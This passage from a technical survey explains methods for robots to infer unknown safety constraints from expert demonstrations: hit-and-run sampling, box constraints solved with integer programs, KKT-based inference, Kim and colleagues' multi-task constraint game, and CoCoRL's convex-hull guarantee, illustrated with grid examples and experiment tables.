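The program samples such a region with a method called hit-and-run. It starts at a point in the region, such as $(1,0)$, picks a random direction, and works out how far it can go each way before leaving the region. It jumps to a random point on the segment between those two limits, then repeats the process from there. After enough jumps, the samples spread evenly over the region. With five free stops instead of one, each sample would be a point in ten dimensions that describes a whole trajectory, but the steps would be the same.

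How hard this is depends on the robot's dynamics and the cost. If the dynamics are linear and the cost is quadratic, as in the example, the region is an ellipsoid and the ends of each line follow from a quadratic equation. For other convex costs, the program must search for the ends numerically. In the general case, the line may leave the region and re-enter it farther along. The program then tries a random point on a long stretch of the line and, if the point falls outside the region, shortens the stretch and tries again, so it needs many more jumps to cover the region.

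Missing some of the lower-cost trajectories doesn't by itself make the answer wrong. Each sample adds a true statement about the unsafe set, so having fewer samples just leaves more possible sets. But samples differ greatly in how much they reveal. Suppose a demonstration has twelve stops, and the program varies the ten between start and goal all at once. If the new trajectory crosses ten unvisited cells, it shows only that at least one of them is unsafe, which excludes one of the 1,024 combinations of safe and unsafe cells. If the program instead moves a single stop and leaves the other eleven where the expert put them, the new stop must be unsafe, because the other eleven are known to be safe. This excludes half of all the possible sets.

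For this reason the program samples short segments of the demonstrations. It can sample them separately from the rest of the trajectory if the cost is summed along the trajectory, because lowering a segment's cost then lowers the total. But the dynamics can force the program to vary a longer stretch, which gives less precise information about which states are unsafe. A car, for example, can't shift one point of its path a metre sideways and keep all the others.

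### From a moving point to a human driver

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of simulated dynamics. In a single integrator, the control input directly sets how far and in which direction a point moves at each step. In a double integrator, it sets the point's acceleration, so the point has momentum. A Dubins' car drives forward at constant speed, and the control input sets only how sharply it turns. They also recorded people in a driving simulator and tried a constraint on terrain slope. All computations ran on a 2017 laptop.

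| System | Unsafe region | Trajectories sampled | Time to sample | Time to solve | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | U-shape | 300,000 | 11.5 min | 3 min | zero |
| Double integrator | two polygons | 150,000 | 4.5 min | 4.5 min | similar |
| Dubins' car | polygon | 10,000 | 2 h | 4 min | near zero |
| Driving simulator | box on the road | 10,000 | 1 h | 2 min | highest |
| Hilly terrain | slopes of 0.05 or more | 10,000 | 30 min | 4 min | zero |

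The errors for the first three systems were obtained with the program that favors smooth sets, so the accuracy is partly due to that preference. The cells that the data alone prove unsafe cover much less of the obstacles. The first two systems also move in discrete steps, and only the points they reach at each step have to be safe. Some of the straight lines between these points in the demonstrations cut through the obstacle, as the expert's path clips the edge of the disc in the two-step example.

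With the car, the program marked some free space as unsafe. Some sampled trajectories saved time by driving through the obstacle, then used that time for a detour through an area that no demonstration had visited. The program had to mark at least one cell on each of these trajectories as unsafe, and it sometimes chose a cell in the unvisited area instead of one in the obstacle. A demonstration through that area would have corrected this.

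In the driving simulator, people had to steer round a box and between some trees. Because people don't drive optimally, Chou and colleagues treated a faster trajectory as certainly unsafe only if it took less than 90% of the demonstration's time. Between 90% and 100%, the probability that it was unsafe fell steadily from one to zero. If the person took 20 seconds, a 17-second route was certainly unsafe, and a 19-second route was unsafe with probability one half. The error was the highest of all the experiments, as they had expected, because some of these labels will be wrong.

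The terrain experiment shows how much a good constraint space simplifies the problem. The program had to classify only one variable, the slope, which the researchers had divided into thirty intervals. One safe drive was enough to recover the limit of 0.05 exactly because 0.05 was the edge of an interval. The program could not have recovered a limit of 0.052 exactly, since that value falls inside an interval.

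The main weakness of the 2018 method is that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With ten intervals per dimension, a two-dimensional map of the floor has 100 cells, but a map of a robot hand's pose, which has six dimensions, has a million. Demonstrations can't realistically cover that many cells, and a cell counts as proven safe only if a demonstration passed through it.

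### Boxes instead of cells

In *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, the same three researchers replace the cells by a shape with unknown dimensions. For a box in $n$ dimensions, the unsafe set is

$$\mathcal A(\theta)=\{k:\ \underline\theta_i\le k_i\le\bar\theta_i\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n\},$$

and the learner has to find only the $2n$ numbers in $\theta$, which makes 12 for the pose of a hand instead of a million. The two families of constraints carry over. Every point on a demonstration must lie outside the box, so it must break at least one of the $2n$ inequalities, and at least one point on each cheaper trajectory must lie inside and satisfy them all.

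A solver for linear problems can't handle "at least one" directly, so the program gives each option a switch $b$ that is 0 or 1 and writes the inequality as, for example,

$$k_i\le\bar\theta_i+M(1-b),$$

where $M$ is a very large number. When $b=1$, the inequality applies as usual. When $b=0$, the large number on the right makes it true whatever the box looks like. The program then only has to require that at least one switch is on.

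Knowing the unsafe set's shape lets the learner draw conclusions about places that no trajectory has visited. Suppose the learner knows that the unsafe cells on the small grid form a single rectangle. Any rectangle that contains both the centre and a top corner also contains the top-middle cell, where the expert walked. Both top corners must therefore be safe, and only one of the four sets remains after two tasks.

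*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* applies this to three robots for which a grid of cells would be impractical. The first is a seven-jointed arm that must carry a cup to a person. Its hand must stay inside a box of allowed positions and angles, and two of the three angles may deviate from zero by only 1.5 degrees. From seven computer-generated optimal demonstrations, the program recovered the safe box exactly and the unsafe set almost exactly. Sampling took 12.5 minutes and solving about 2 seconds. A person then gave five demonstrations in virtual reality, with looser limits of about 7 degrees on the same two angles. The program used only trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost, and it could discard a sampled trajectory if no box fitted them all. The recovered limits were close to the true ones, but the limits on one angle were too tight until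 the fifth demonstration, which included extreme values of that angle.

The second robot is a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four propellers, whose state consists of twelve numbers. Two demonstrations were enough to recover the limits on how fast it may rotate about each of three axes. In the third experiment, a simulated arm pushes a block across a table. The program had no equations for the block's motion, so it obtained trajectories by running the simulator, which took two hours per demonstration. Because the arm can move the block only by pushing it, the program could not vary short segments, and the trajectories gave only vague information about the constraint. With the assumption of a single box, two demonstrations still gave a good match and no misclassified points.

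A neural network trained on the same safe and unsafe trajectories did worst where the samples were sparse or the unsafe trajectories were long, as with the quadrotor and the block. The researchers had chosen the demonstrations to be informative, though. In a planar test with a U-shaped obstacle, six chosen demonstrations were enough. With 35 random starts and goals, the program still learned the shape, but it could prove less of the obstacle unsafe because many paths never came near it.

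### When the shape is wrong

When the shape of the unsafe set isn't known in advance, as is often the case, the 2019 method starts with one box and adds another whenever the current number can't fit the data. For the U-shape, which consists of three boxes, the program used two at first and marked too much space as unsafe. After the third demonstration, two boxes could no longer fit the data, and adding a third removed the error. A harder test used an obstacle shaped like a diagonal letter I, which no finite number of upright boxes can reproduce exactly. The program needed 3, 5, 6 and 6 boxes after one, two, three and four demonstrations, and the result came close to the true shape. The neural network did about as well on this test, since it didn't have to build slanted edges out of boxes.

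A learner that adds boxes only when the data can't be explained without them is much better at correcting safe states marked unsafe than unsafe states marked safe. If one box covers two separate obstacles and the gap between them, the first expert who walks through the gap shows that the box is wrong. But suppose both the centre and the top-left corner of the small grid are unsafe, and the learner, assuming one rectangle, concludes that the corner is safe. No expert will enter the corner, and no shortest path between other cells would have gone through it, so every future recording will fit the single rectangle. The learner will never add a second one, and a planner may eventually send the robot into the corner.

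It is safer to allow more boxes than the obstacle could need. With two rectangles allowed, both top corners become unknown again, which is correct but less useful. The researchers acknowledge that demonstrations alone can't show how many boxes are enough, so an upper bound has to come from another source. In a cluttered kitchen, this seems to replace one problem with another, because a generous bound may leave the robot sure of very little. This is less of a worry for limits on tilt or speed, where a single range per variable is usually a reasonable assumption.

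### Replacing samples with optimality conditions

Sampling also fails for demonstrations that are only locally optimal, like the walk round the longer side of the pillar. In 2020, Chou and colleagues therefore dropped the samples and used the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a locally optimal trajectory must satisfy. Suppose a trajectory $\xi$ minimises the cost $c(\xi)$ subject to equations $h_j(\xi)=0$, such as the dynamics, and inequalities $g_i(\xi)\le0$, some of which depend on the unknown $\theta$. Then there are numbers $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_j$, called multipliers, with

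$$g_i(\xi)\le0,\qquad h_j(\xi)=0,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,\qquad \lambda_i\,g_i(\xi)=0,$$

$$\nabla c(\xi)+\sum_i\lambda_i\nabla g_i(\xi)+\sum_j\nu_j\nabla h_j(\xi)=0.$$

The last equation is like the balance of forces on a ball that has rolled downhill and come to rest against a fence. The slope pushes the ball one way, the fence pushes back with force $\lambda$, and the two forces cancel. The fence can push but not pull, so $\lambda$ is never negative. It can push only when the ball touches it, so either $\lambda$ or the distance $g$ is zero.

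A planner finds the best trajectory under a known constraint, while the learner infers the constraint from that trajectory. In the two-step example, the expert stopped at $(1,0.5)$, where the gradient of the cost is $(0,2)$. The expert could have reduced the cost by moving down, so a constraint must have prevented it. Suppose the learner knows that the unsafe region consists of everything below some height $\theta$, so that $g=\theta-y$ and its gradient is $(0,-1)$. The gradients cancel only if $\lambda=2$. Since $\lambda$ isn't zero, $g$ must be zero at that point, so the learner recovers $\theta=0.5$ from one demonstration without sampling any trajectories.

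Because the conditions compare the demonstration only with tiny changes to it, they also hold for the person who walks round the pillar on the left. The left side of the pillar is enough to explain that path, so the learner concludes nothing about the right side. However, each demonstration proves less. If the unsafe region could have any depth, a thin bar just below $(1,0.5)$ would satisfy the conditions, whereas the argument from better routes rules out the whole disc.

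The learner also no longer has to know the cost exactly. Suppose the expert weights sideways steps by an unknown $\gamma$, so that the gradient in the example becomes $(0,2\gamma)$. For any positive $\gamma$, the multiplier is $2\gamma$ and the boundary is still at 0.5. If $\gamma$ could be zero, the expert may not have cared about the height, and the learner could not infer a constraint from the detour. The program can estimate such weights along with the constraint as long as the cost is linear in them.

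Chou and colleagues show in a planar experiment that the number of unknown weights matters less than which objectives the weights allow. The program recovered a box-shaped obstacle completely with 20 weights, all positive, but it learned nothing with only two weights that could also be negative, because the expert might have been trying to make the path as long as possible.

The conditions contain products of unknowns, which are awkward for a solver. For boxes and other shapes whose sides keep a fixed direction, switches like those in the 2019 method remove these products without approximation. For more general shapes, the program solves a looser problem that can still prove individual points safe or unsafe but can't produce $\theta$. Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the conditions exactly, so the program searches for the constraint that violates the conditions least, and its guarantee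 no longer holds.

### A bartender, some glassware and two buildings

The largest test with human demonstrations has a seven-jointed arm serve drinks. The arm must keep the drink upright, avoid the counter and the cabinet, and not come too close to the customer or sweep towards them. Together, these rules have 15 unknown numbers. Chou and colleagues recorded five demonstrations in virtual reality and represented the arm by 18 points on its surface. The program solved for the 15 numbers in 17.2 seconds. It then used further queries to work out the safe and unsafe sets, which matched the true ones. The 2019 method learned the limits on tilt fairly well, but it failed to learn that the counter and the cabinet were unsafe. Checking 18 points at every moment made its integer program so large that it could use only a few sampled trajectories.

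In another test, a quadrotor with a fragile load has to fly past two buildings and stay within limits on its tilt, rotation speed and control inputs. These constraints have 23 unknown numbers, and the program solved for them in 19.4 seconds from six computer-generated demonstrations. It started with one box per constraint and found that the positions needed a second. It had only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each of six cost weights, while the 2019 method had the exact cost. Even so, the 2019 method was competitive only on some of the simpler limits and did badly on the buildings. In theory, a complete set of lower-cost trajectories reveals at least as much as the KKT conditions, but for a system like this the samples are far from complete.

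These experiments also test the claim that any planner can use the result. For the bartender and the quadrotor, the program extracted regions it had proven safe and passed them to two different planners, which found new trajectories inside them. For an arm that must keep clear of some glassware, the program instead checked whether each position a third planner considered was safe. Each check took 0.073 seconds on average, and planning two trajectories took 2 and 6 minutes. The same approach would be very slow for the bartender, where one check took between 12 and 16 seconds, so a thousand checks would take more than three hours.

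The quadrotor's demonstrations came from an optimiser that minimised a cost of exactly the form the learner assumed. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it provides little evidence of how well the algorithm would learn from people. The bartender example provides better evidence, although it covers only one scene, in which the furniture was already box-shaped.

### Choosing demonstrations and learning the dynamics

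The 2020 paper lists two drawbacks of its method. The method needs the equations of the dynamics, whereas the 2019 method can work with just a simulator. Each demonstration also adds variables to the optimization program, so even uninformative ones increase the computation.

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) lets the learner choose the start and goal of the next demonstration. It replaces the boxes with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best guess and an uncertainty at every point. The program uses the KKT conditions to find where the existing demonstrations touch the boundary and fits the Gaussian process to those places. It then draws several plausible constraints, finds the most uncertain point on the boundary of each, and picks a start and goal between which an efficient path should touch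 that point. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, and on a real seven-jointed arm, this recovered the constraint more accurately than choosing starts and goals at random. The method requires a demonstrator who is willing to perform whichever tasks the program picks.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) try to remove the need for known dynamics. Their program learns a model of the dynamics from the expert's movements, then uses it to generate behaviour close to the demonstrations that would have earned more reward. It treats this behaviour as unsafe, as in the 2018 argument about better routes that the expert didn't take. A neural network learns the constraint from these generated examples, with a penalty for departing from an approximate form of the KKT conditions. Zhang and colleagues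 report safer behaviour from less data than earlier methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings, and their method needs no recordings of unsafe behaviour.

With a learned model, however, an apparent shortcut may be impossible for the robot to take. If the model underestimates how much room a car needs to turn, it will predict a quick route round a corner, and the learner will infer that the expert avoided the corner for safety. The model was trained only on the expert's movements, so such errors become more likely the more the invented behaviour differs from them.

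## A shared constraint judged by the behaviour it produces

Kim and colleagues think that recovering the true constraint is the wrong goal, calling it "a red herring on realistic problems". If two constraints differ only in states that the expert never visits, no demonstration can show which one is right, and realistic problems have a great many such states. They instead want an agent trained under the learned constraint to be at least as safe as the expert and to earn at least as much reward. The constraint may be wrong about a staircase, as long as no task gives the robot a reason to go near it.

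The method needs each task's reward and a simulator in which agents can practise. It works without the equations of the dynamics, and the constraint can be a neural network.

### A game between an agent and a constraint

To train an agent under a given constraint $c$, the program again uses the reward $r-\lambda c$ and adjusts the weight $\lambda$, or multiplier, until the agent stays within the limit. With $J(\pi,c)$ as the expected total cost over an episode of $T$ steps, and a step size $\eta$, each adjustment is

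$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J(\pi,c)-\text{limit})\}.$$

On the grid, let the centre have cost 1, the limit be 0 and $\eta$ be 0.5. With $\lambda=0$, the agent walks through the centre. The multiplier then rises to 0.5, but this is less than the 0.83 that the shortcut saves, so the agent keeps the same path. When the multiplier reaches 1, the agent switches to a detour.

To learn the constraint as well, the program starts from a set $\mathcal F$ of candidates that contains the true constraint $c^*$. It looks for the policy that solves

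$$\min_\pi\; J(\pi_E,r)-J(\pi,r)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal F}\,\big[J(\pi,c)-J(\pi_E,c)\big]\le 0.$$

The agent has to be at least as safe as the expert under every candidate, because any of them might be the true one. Kim and colleagues treat this as a zero-sum game between two programs. The policy player trains the agent, and the constraint player picks the constraint that makes the agent look worst in comparison with the expert. Each round has two steps:

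1. The policy player finds the most rewarding policy whose total cost under the current constraint is no higher than the expert's.
2. The constraint player looks at the agents from all rounds so far and picks the constraint under which they exceed the expert's cost by the most. A penalty, called a regulariser, keeps its choice from jumping about between rounds.

Suppose each cell on the grid has a cost between 0 and 1 that starts at 0. In the first round, the agent takes the straight route through the centre. The expert never visits the centre, so the constraint player raises its cost. In the second round, the agent has to choose between two equally good detours. If it chooses at random, it crosses the bottom-middle cell half the time, so the constraint player raises that cell's cost too. From the third round on, the agent behaves exactly like the expert. The learned constraint succeeds by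 Kim and colleagues' standard, even though it includes an unfounded ban.

Their Theorem 3.1 guarantees that at least one of the constraints picked during the game leads to a policy $\pi$ with

$$J(\pi,c^*)-J(\pi_E,c^*)\le\bar\epsilon\,T\qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi,r)\ge J(\pi_E,r).$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the constraint player's average regret, or how much more it could have gained per step by playing the best single constraint in every round. Standard methods for picking the constraint reduce this regret to zero as the number of rounds grows.

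For reward, the proof uses the fact that the expert's own policy always meets the limit, so the best policy within the limit earns at least as much as the expert. For safety, the constraint player has low regret, so it must gain at least almost as much as it would have by playing $c^*$ in every round. But it never gains anything, because the agent keeps to the limit in each round. So the agents' true cost can't exceed the expert's by much on average, and at least one round must be as good as the average.

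As an anonymous reviewer pointed out to Kim and colleagues, the expert doesn't have to be optimal for this to work. But the guarantee still allows the agent to incur more cost than the expert, for example 10 more units with 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.01. The proof also assumes that the policy player solves its problem exactly and that the program is given the expert's expected totals, which in practice it has to estimate from a few recordings. A robot that copied the expert would also satisfy both conditions, so the main reason to learn a constraint instead is to use it for other tasks.

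### One constraint, many tasks

For other tasks, the unfounded ban on the bottom-middle cell is a problem. It gets worse with the common practice of rewarding the agent for some randomness, because the agent then visits every state it can reach, and the constraint player has reason to forbid everything the expert didn't do. Kim and colleagues therefore collect demonstrations of $K$ tasks that have different rewards but the same dynamics and the same constraint. The game becomes

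$$\max_{c}\;\min_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^K}\;\max_{\lambda^1,\dots,\lambda^K>0}\;\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[J(\pi_E^k,r^k-\lambda^kc)-J(\pi^k,r^k-\lambda^kc)\Big].$$

All tasks share the constraint $c$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda^k$, which avoids the contradiction that a single shared penalty ran into. Before the first round, the program discards every candidate under which any of the experts has a total cost above zero. A round then goes as follows:

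1. For each task, the program trains an agent to earn as much of that task's reward as it can while keeping its total cost under the current constraint at or below zero.
2. It pools the agents' behaviour over all tasks and all rounds so far, and does the same with the experts' demonstrations.
3. It picks the remaining candidate that penalises the agents most relative to the experts, again with a regulariser.

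After the last round, it keeps the constraint that does best on validation data.

On the grid, the second expert walked along the bottom row, so every remaining candidate gives those three cells a cost of zero. In the first round, the first task's agent crosses the centre and the second task's agent walks along the bottom like the expert. The constraint player then raises the cost of the centre. In the next round, the first agent may take either detour around it, and the constraint player can no longer penalise the lower one.

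The cost of the top corners remains undetermined. An agent that only maximises reward never goes there, so their cost doesn't affect the game and depends only on the regulariser or the neural network. The integer program of Chou and colleagues would identify the corners as unknown. Their cost matters only when a new task sends the agent to one of them.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* later built on the multi-task game to learn functions that a controller can use to stay within safe states. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, used the game to study whether the learned constraint also includes states where no violation has happened yet but one is unavoidable. They ran five rounds with about 200 tasks for a simple simulated car. They stopped at 200 because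 each round requires training a new agent for every task. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the experts' coverage.

### What exact recovery would take

Kim and colleagues give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the constraint. It uses the occupancy measure $\rho_\pi$, which lists how often policy $\pi$ takes each action in each state. The total cost of a policy is a weighted sum, $\langle\rho_\pi,c\rangle$. With a limit of zero, the occupancy measures of safe policies all lie on the plane $\langle\rho,c^*\rangle=0$ or on one side of it. If the constraint keeps an expert from earning more reward, the expert's cost will reach the limit, so its occupancy measure will lie on the plane. Enough of these points determine the plane, just as two points determine a line.

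With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, Lemma 3.2 requires $|S||A|$ distinct optimal experts. Each must be limited by the constraint, and no expert's occupancy measure may be a mixture of the others'. The true constraint is then orthogonal to all the differences between these measures, and Kim and colleagues conclude that it is the only such vector up to scale. (Strictly, a constraint with the same value everywhere is also orthogonal to the differences, since all occupancy measures have the same total, but the limit of zero rules it out.) Even the three-by-three grid has 40 combinations of a cell and a step, so it would need 40 experts.

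An even more restrictive condition is that each expert's occupancy measure must lie in the interior of the set of possible occupancy measures, which means the expert uses every available state-action pair at least some of the time. An expert who never enters a forbidden cell doesn't meet this condition, so the lemma doesn't cover hard constraints like the ban on the centre.

It hardly covers soft constraints either. Suppose someone climbing as high as they can in a sloping field reaches a straight fence. They will stop partway along the fence only if the ground is level along it, so that the slope points straight at the fence. Similarly, an optimal expert can stop at an interior point of the limit only if the task's reward is a multiple of the constraint, apart from parts that no policy can influence, so every task would have to reward exactly what the constraint restricts.

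This makes exact recovery look even less realistic than Kim and colleagues suggest, although the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the lemma allows the constraint to take any value at every state and action. Chou and colleagues need far less to prove a single cell unsafe.

### Safety on average over tasks

The alternative is to assume that the training tasks and all future tasks come independently from the same distribution. The learner then only needs a constraint that works well on average. For a candidate $c$, let $V(c)$ be the average over all tasks of $J(\pi^\tau,c)-J(\pi_E^\tau,c)$, where $\pi^\tau$ is the agent trained under $c$ for task $\tau$. Lemma 3.3 concerns how many tasks the learner needs to estimate this average for every candidate at once. If the error may be at most $\epsilon$ per step, and the estimates may fail with probability $p$, the constants in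 the proof give

$$K\ \ge\ \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{p}.$$

With 1,000 candidates and $p=0.05$, an error of 0.1 per step requires about 2,120 tasks, an error of 0.05 about 8,480, and an error of 0.01 about 212,000. Halving the error takes four times as many tasks. Adding candidates increases the number of tasks much more slowly, and a million candidates would need only about 3,500 tasks at an error of 0.1.

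A new task has no expert whose cost could serve as the limit. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that the experts' true cost is at most zero on average and that every candidate constraint leaves at least one policy available. With this many tasks, Theorem 3.5 guarantees, with probability at least $1-p$, that one of the constraints picked during the game satisfies

$$\mathbb E_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,c^*)-J(\pi^\tau_E,c^*)\big]\le\bar\epsilon\,T+3\epsilon T,\qquad \mathbb E_\tau\big[J(\pi^\tau,r^\tau)-J(\pi^\tau_E,r^\tau)\big]\ge-2\epsilon T.$$

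As stated, the theorem requires $T^2$ times as many tasks, but the number above is enough for the proof. One of the three $\epsilon$ terms comes from estimating the averages. The other two come from the small chance that the learned constraint forbids what an expert would do in a new task, which can also make the agent lose reward.

The guarantee only limits the average over tasks, so it allows serious failures on individual tasks. With 100 steps per task, $\epsilon=0.05$ and no regret, the agent may incur up to 15 more units of cost per task than the expert, on average. It could reach that limit by breaking the constraint at every step in 15% of the tasks and never in the others. A household robot could therefore satisfy the guarantee and still break a plate every time it does one particular chore.

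The theorem also depends more on safe demonstrations than its assumption implies. The assumption requires only an average of zero, so an expert could break the true constraint in one task and make up for it in others. But the program discards every candidate that any training expert violates. A single violation would therefore remove the true constraint before the first round, and the proof needs that constraint to be among the candidates.

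### The ant and the maze

The first experiments use the simulated Ant robot, which is rewarded for moving in the positive $x$ direction. In one task its speed may not exceed 0.75, and in another it must stay where $0.5x-y\le0$, on one side of a sloping line. Kim and colleagues trained the expert agents with the true constraint, and each expert provided 20 recordings. The learned constraint was a linear function of the speed alone or the position alone, so the program mainly had to find a threshold or a slope.

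After ten rounds, the slope was correct to three decimal places and the speed limit was off by 0.006. The agents earned slightly more than the experts. When the researchers added random noise to the experts' actions, the program no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the new agents still earned more than the noisy experts and were just as safe. This is good evidence that a constraint can be somewhat wrong and still useful.

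The implementation departs from the theory in a few ways. To save training time, each round starts with an agent that imitates the expert. The agent also receives the current value of the constraint as an extra input, which the researchers found crucial. Finally, they loosen the limit at first, because the expert's cost under a poor early constraint can be so low that no agent learns anything while trying to match it.

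The multi-task experiment uses a maze of ten by ten cells. The Ant starts at the top left or the bottom left and has to reach a goal in one of the ten cells of the rightmost column. It can walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall costs 1. A planner picks a route from cell to cell and a trained controller carries out the moves, which makes the reinforcement learning problem easier than controlling the Ant's joints directly.

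Kim and colleagues compared four ways of using the demonstrations:

| Training | Goals wrongly marked as wall |
|---|---|
| One task | 7 of 10 |
| Average of ten single-task constraints | 6 of 10 |
| Maximum of ten single-task constraints | 10 of 10 |
| One constraint trained on all ten tasks | 0 of 10 |

The single-task constraint included all 36 true wall cells, but also 15 false ones. After its values were averaged within each cell and thresholded, the joint constraint matched the true maze in all 100 cells. The agents trained with the joint constraint matched the experts' reward and safety after one round.

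It isn't surprising that the average and the maximum failed. If only one expert walked through a cell, only that expert's network has evidence that the cell is free, and the other nine outweigh it in the average. With the maximum, a single network can create a false wall, and one such wall closed the only corridor to the right side. The minimum would have been a more natural choice, since it marks a cell as wall only if all ten networks do, but the paper doesn't report it. The maze therefore shows convincingly that pooling the data helps, but it doesn't establish that the networks have to be trained together.

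The experiment also doesn't test the guarantee for new tasks, because the program had demonstrations for all ten goals. Ten tasks are far too few for Theorem 3.5 to give a useful guarantee, so the good result must be due in large part to the simple maze and the well-placed goals.

### The dispute over recovering the constraint

Kim and colleagues praise the work of Chou and colleagues as the closest to their own but raise several objections, including that the method needs special solvers that depend on knowing the general shape of the constraint. This objection fits the 2019 method, which uses boxes, better than the 2018 method they cite, which uses cells. The 2018 method does, however, need different samplers for different dynamics and costs. Kim and colleagues also specified the form of the constraint themselves in the Ant experiments, where they chose a linear constraint on the correct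 variable.

They also object that the method has to sample uniformly from all trajectories that beat the expert's. In their experiments, the Ant's state has 30 dimensions and an episode lasts more than 1,000 steps, so samples can't come close to covering the space of trajectories. This is a serious difficulty, but the method doesn't depend on uniform coverage. Missing samples only leave more cells unknown, though for a robot like the Ant that might be nearly all of them.

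The theory can handle suboptimal experts. Chou and colleagues allow from the start for an expert whose cost is up to a fraction $\delta$ above the best safe cost, and with their stricter cut-off for unsafe trajectories, the proofs that particular cells are unsafe still hold. Kim and colleagues mention experts with a known margin of this kind in their appendix. However, Chou and colleagues' method requires a known $\delta$, and a large $\delta$ leaves little to learn. The version for human drivers, which replaces the strict cut-off with probabilities, doesn't guarantee that particular cells are unsafe. Theorem 3.1 doesn't need $\delta$, because it compares the agent with the expert and not with the best safe policy.

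The same appendix has a head-to-head comparison on the two Ant tasks, averaged over three training runs. The numbers for reward and cost are differences from the expert, so a positive cost means that the agent was less safe:

| Constraint | Method | Error in the constraint | Reward | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | game, 1 round | 0.052 | −569 | −270 |
| Position | game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
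| Position | adapted baseline | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | game, 1 round | 0.249 | −12 | +244 |
| Speed | game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | adapted baseline | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

The game clearly outperforms the baseline after ten rounds, but the baseline lacks most of what distinguishes the 2018 method. Since sampling trajectories was infeasible, Kim and colleagues trained an agent without the constraint and collected the trajectories on which it earned more than the expert. They also replaced the integer program with a regression that raises the constraint's values on the agent's behaviour and lowers them on the expert's. The integer program requires only that each better trajectory contain at least one unsafe cell, whereas the regression can also raise the values on harmless parts of a trajectory. The comparison covers only single tasks, so it does not test the pooling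 across tasks for which Chou and colleagues designed their method.

The table shows that repeating the process helps. On the speed task, the baseline was about as accurate as the game after one round, and safer. The game's advantage came from the later rounds, because each new agent avoids what the current constraint already forbids and so reveals where the constraint is still too loose.

The two sides disagree less on the larger question than the phrase "red herring" suggests. Chou and colleagues promise only to find cells that are certainly unsafe, not to recover the whole unsafe set, and those cells are useful if a planner must later handle tasks unlike those in the recordings. Kim and colleagues' standard makes more sense when a robot has too many dimensions to map and its future tasks resemble its past ones. Yet their most impressive result is a complete map of a maze, which an agent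 needs precisely when a new task takes it somewhere unexpected.

Both methods also assume that the learner knows what each expert was trying to achieve. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* relaxes this assumption by positing a few types of expert, who share hard constraints but weigh a common set of objectives differently. The program estimates the types, their weights and the constraints together, and the only candidates for forbidden states are those that no expert visited.

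## Trusting only demonstrated behaviour and its mixtures

A recording of someone driving through a junction doesn't show what the driver wanted, such as whether they were in a hurry or just like to brake early. Lindner and colleagues therefore designed CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), which doesn't need the experts' rewards. Its safety guarantee holds as long as every expert was safe, even if they were bad at their tasks, but the tradeoff is that the method permits very little behaviour.

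### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

CoCoRL describes each state and action by a list of features $\mathbf f(s,a)$, such as whether the car is over the speed limit. The feature expectations of a policy are the expected discounted totals

$$\mathbf f(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf f(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The method assumes that each unknown cost is a weighted sum of the features, with weights $\phi_j$, so a policy is safe if $\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi)\le\epsilon_j$ for every $j$. If two policies meet this limit, any weighted average of their feature expectations meets it too:

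$$\phi_j^\top\big(\lambda\,\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf f(\pi_2)\big)=\lambda\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)\,\phi_j^\top\mathbf f(\pi_2)\le\epsilon_j.$$

The safe policies form a convex set. One way to average the two experts is to pick one at random before each trip and copy that expert throughout. Any other policy with the same totals is just as safe, because the costs depend only on the totals.

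Suppose the two features are speeding and driving too close to other cars, and two safe drivers have totals of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.2). A policy at (0.4, 0.5) lies halfway between them, so CoCoRL certifies it. A policy at (0.5, 0.6) isn't on the line between them, so CoCoRL rejects it. The true constraint might be $3x+2y\le2.2$, which both drivers meet exactly, while the rejected policy reaches 2.7. More generally, Corollary 1 shows that for any policy outside the convex hull (the set of all mixtures of the demonstrations), some set of constraints forbids that policy and still makes every expert's behaviour safe and optimal for some reward. Without further assumptions, no set of policies larger than the hull is guaranteed to be safe.

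Liu and colleagues call this a "worst-case (pessimistic)" constraint. A policy at (0.3, 0.4) speeds less and keeps a better distance than the certified one at (0.4, 0.5), but CoCoRL rejects it too. CoCoRL has no built-in assumption that speeding is bad, and a rule requiring $3x+2y$ to be at least 2.2 would also fit both drivers. A learner that assumed more speeding or tailgating never makes a driver safer could accept the more careful policy.

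The guarantee also depends on the right features. Suppose the only feature is how far a robot is to the right of a pillar's centre, and one expert passes a metre to the left while another passes a metre to the right. Their average feature value is zero, the same as for a robot that drives straight into the pillar. Mixing the two experts' policies is still safe, but the program would also certify the collision as safe, because the cost of hitting a pillar isn't a weighted sum of sideways positions. With finitely many states and actions, using the visits to each state-action pair as features avoids the problem but requires a great many features.

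### Turning the hull into constraints

A third safe driver at (0.7, 0.8) turns the line into a triangle. The policy at (0.5, 0.6) is now an equal mixture of the three drivers, so CoCoRL accepts it. Three inequalities describe the triangle:

$$3x+2y\ge2.2,\qquad 6x-y\le3.4,\qquad y\le0.8.$$

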